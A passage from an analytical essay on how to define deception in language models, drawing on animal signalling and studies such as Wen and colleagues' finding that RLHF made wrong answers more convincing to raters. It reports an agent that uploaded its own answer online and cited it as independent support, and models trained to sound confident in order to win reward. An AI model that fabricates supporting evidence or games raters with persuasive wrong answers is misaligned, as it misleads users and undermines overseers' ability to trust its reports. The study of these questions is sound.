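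The developer's gain is another candidate. Chen and colleagues mention continued use and positive evaluations as possible benefits. Outsiders can observe these more easily than training rewards, but almost any pleasing answer might bring them, including an invented reference that happens to impress someone. The survey classes such an invention as an error, not as deception. A developer's gain can explain why an output occurs only if it affects which outputs the developer trains for or which version it releases.

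The receiver whose response benefits a language model may not be the one now reading its output. The male firefly is both the receiver misled by the flash and the meal, but a language model is rewarded by a grader in training and read by a user later. If false reports fooled graders in training, the model may keep producing them after release, even if every user checks the logs and isn't fooled. A model that earned points for guesses matching an answer key may mislead users by guessing, though its guesses never misled a grader. Definitions of deception in animals are written for a single receiver, so for language models it seems best to ask separately which receiver's mistakes explain the output and which receiver it misleads now.

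Engadget describes an incident in which an unreleased OpenAI agent had to name lakes larger than 5 million square metres and cite a web page for its answer. It found the right lakes but had no page to cite, so it uploaded its answer to the internet and cited that. A reader who only wanted to know about the lakes ended up better informed, but one who relied on the citation as independent support did not. A label based on whether the answer was correct would miss the deception.

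McWhirter's misuse test also requires a population of senders. If the population is a single assistant that always behaves the same way, none of its false reports is a misuse, even if one report in ten is false. If the population is all assistants, the same assistant's false reports are misuses when an average of 2% of all such reports are false, but not when 25% are, because it is then more reliable than the rest. A label based on this test would become more favourable as other developers released worse assistants.

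Human writers seem a better choice, because users learned from other people what "I ran the tests" means. A reader's comment on *Comment on “Deception as Cooperation”* supports this choice, although it isn't about language models. According to the comment, most senders use signals in ways that help listeners who take them to represent reality, and deceivers exploit the resulting trust. But the choice may stop being suitable if assistants come to write most reports of this kind, because users will then learn from them instead, and the current misuse will become normal.

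### Whether approval makes wrong answers more convincing

Many developers train models partly on people's judgements of which answers are better. This could reward deception directly, because people may approve of a wrong answer that convinces them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues tested this by giving people only a few minutes to judge each answer from models before and after training on human feedback. The training made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for questions about a long text and by about 18 for programming problems.

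Such a change affects even a reader who knows about it. Suppose that half of a model's answers are wrong and that people accept 90% of the right ones. If they accept 40% of the wrong ones, 31% of the answers they accept are wrong. If they instead accept 64% of the wrong ones, 42% of the answers they accept are wrong. Approval is then weaker evidence that an answer is right, although the model is as accurate as before.

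*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that the people who rate answers often prefer fluent, confident ones to hedged ones. The reward model, a program that learns to predict their ratings, picks up this preference, and the language model learns to sound confident because that earns reward. The paper adds that most well-known benchmarks give no credit for expressing uncertainty. This argument about incentives doesn't measure how much they change what readers believe. *Wrong with Confidence* found the unhedged mistakes that the argument would predict, but its figures don't show whether training on people's ratings produced them. Models might also leave out hedges because the text they learned from does, or because graders rewarded guesses.

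Developers may be able to reverse the effect. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Mowshowitz describes that model as considerably more honest than its predecessor, especially when it works by itself. He suggests that Anthropic removed some training on adversarial situations to avoid encouraging dishonesty, and that this probably explains why the model got worse at resisting malicious instructions hidden in what it reads. If he is right, what a developer rewards can change how honest a model is in tasks largely unrelated to the training.

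Of the language-model cases, the one Wen and colleagues studied is most like the firefly's. Raters accept a wrong answer because it has convinced them, and their acceptance makes similar answers more common. Wen and colleagues do not make this comparison, and it is weakened by the possibility that training might reward a clear, detailed style that makes right answers more convincing too. Convincing wrong answers would then be a by-product of that style, as a weak crab's display may be a by-product of a display that mostly benefits strong crabs.

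A developer could separate these explanations by training two copies of a model on the same tasks, one with hurried raters and the other with raters who had the correct answers and plenty of time. If convincing mistakes became common only in the first copy, the raters' errors would explain them, and the mistakes would be deceptive under any definition that depends on why the output occurs. If they became equally common in both, the explanation would be that training rewarded the convincing style when it accompanied right answers.
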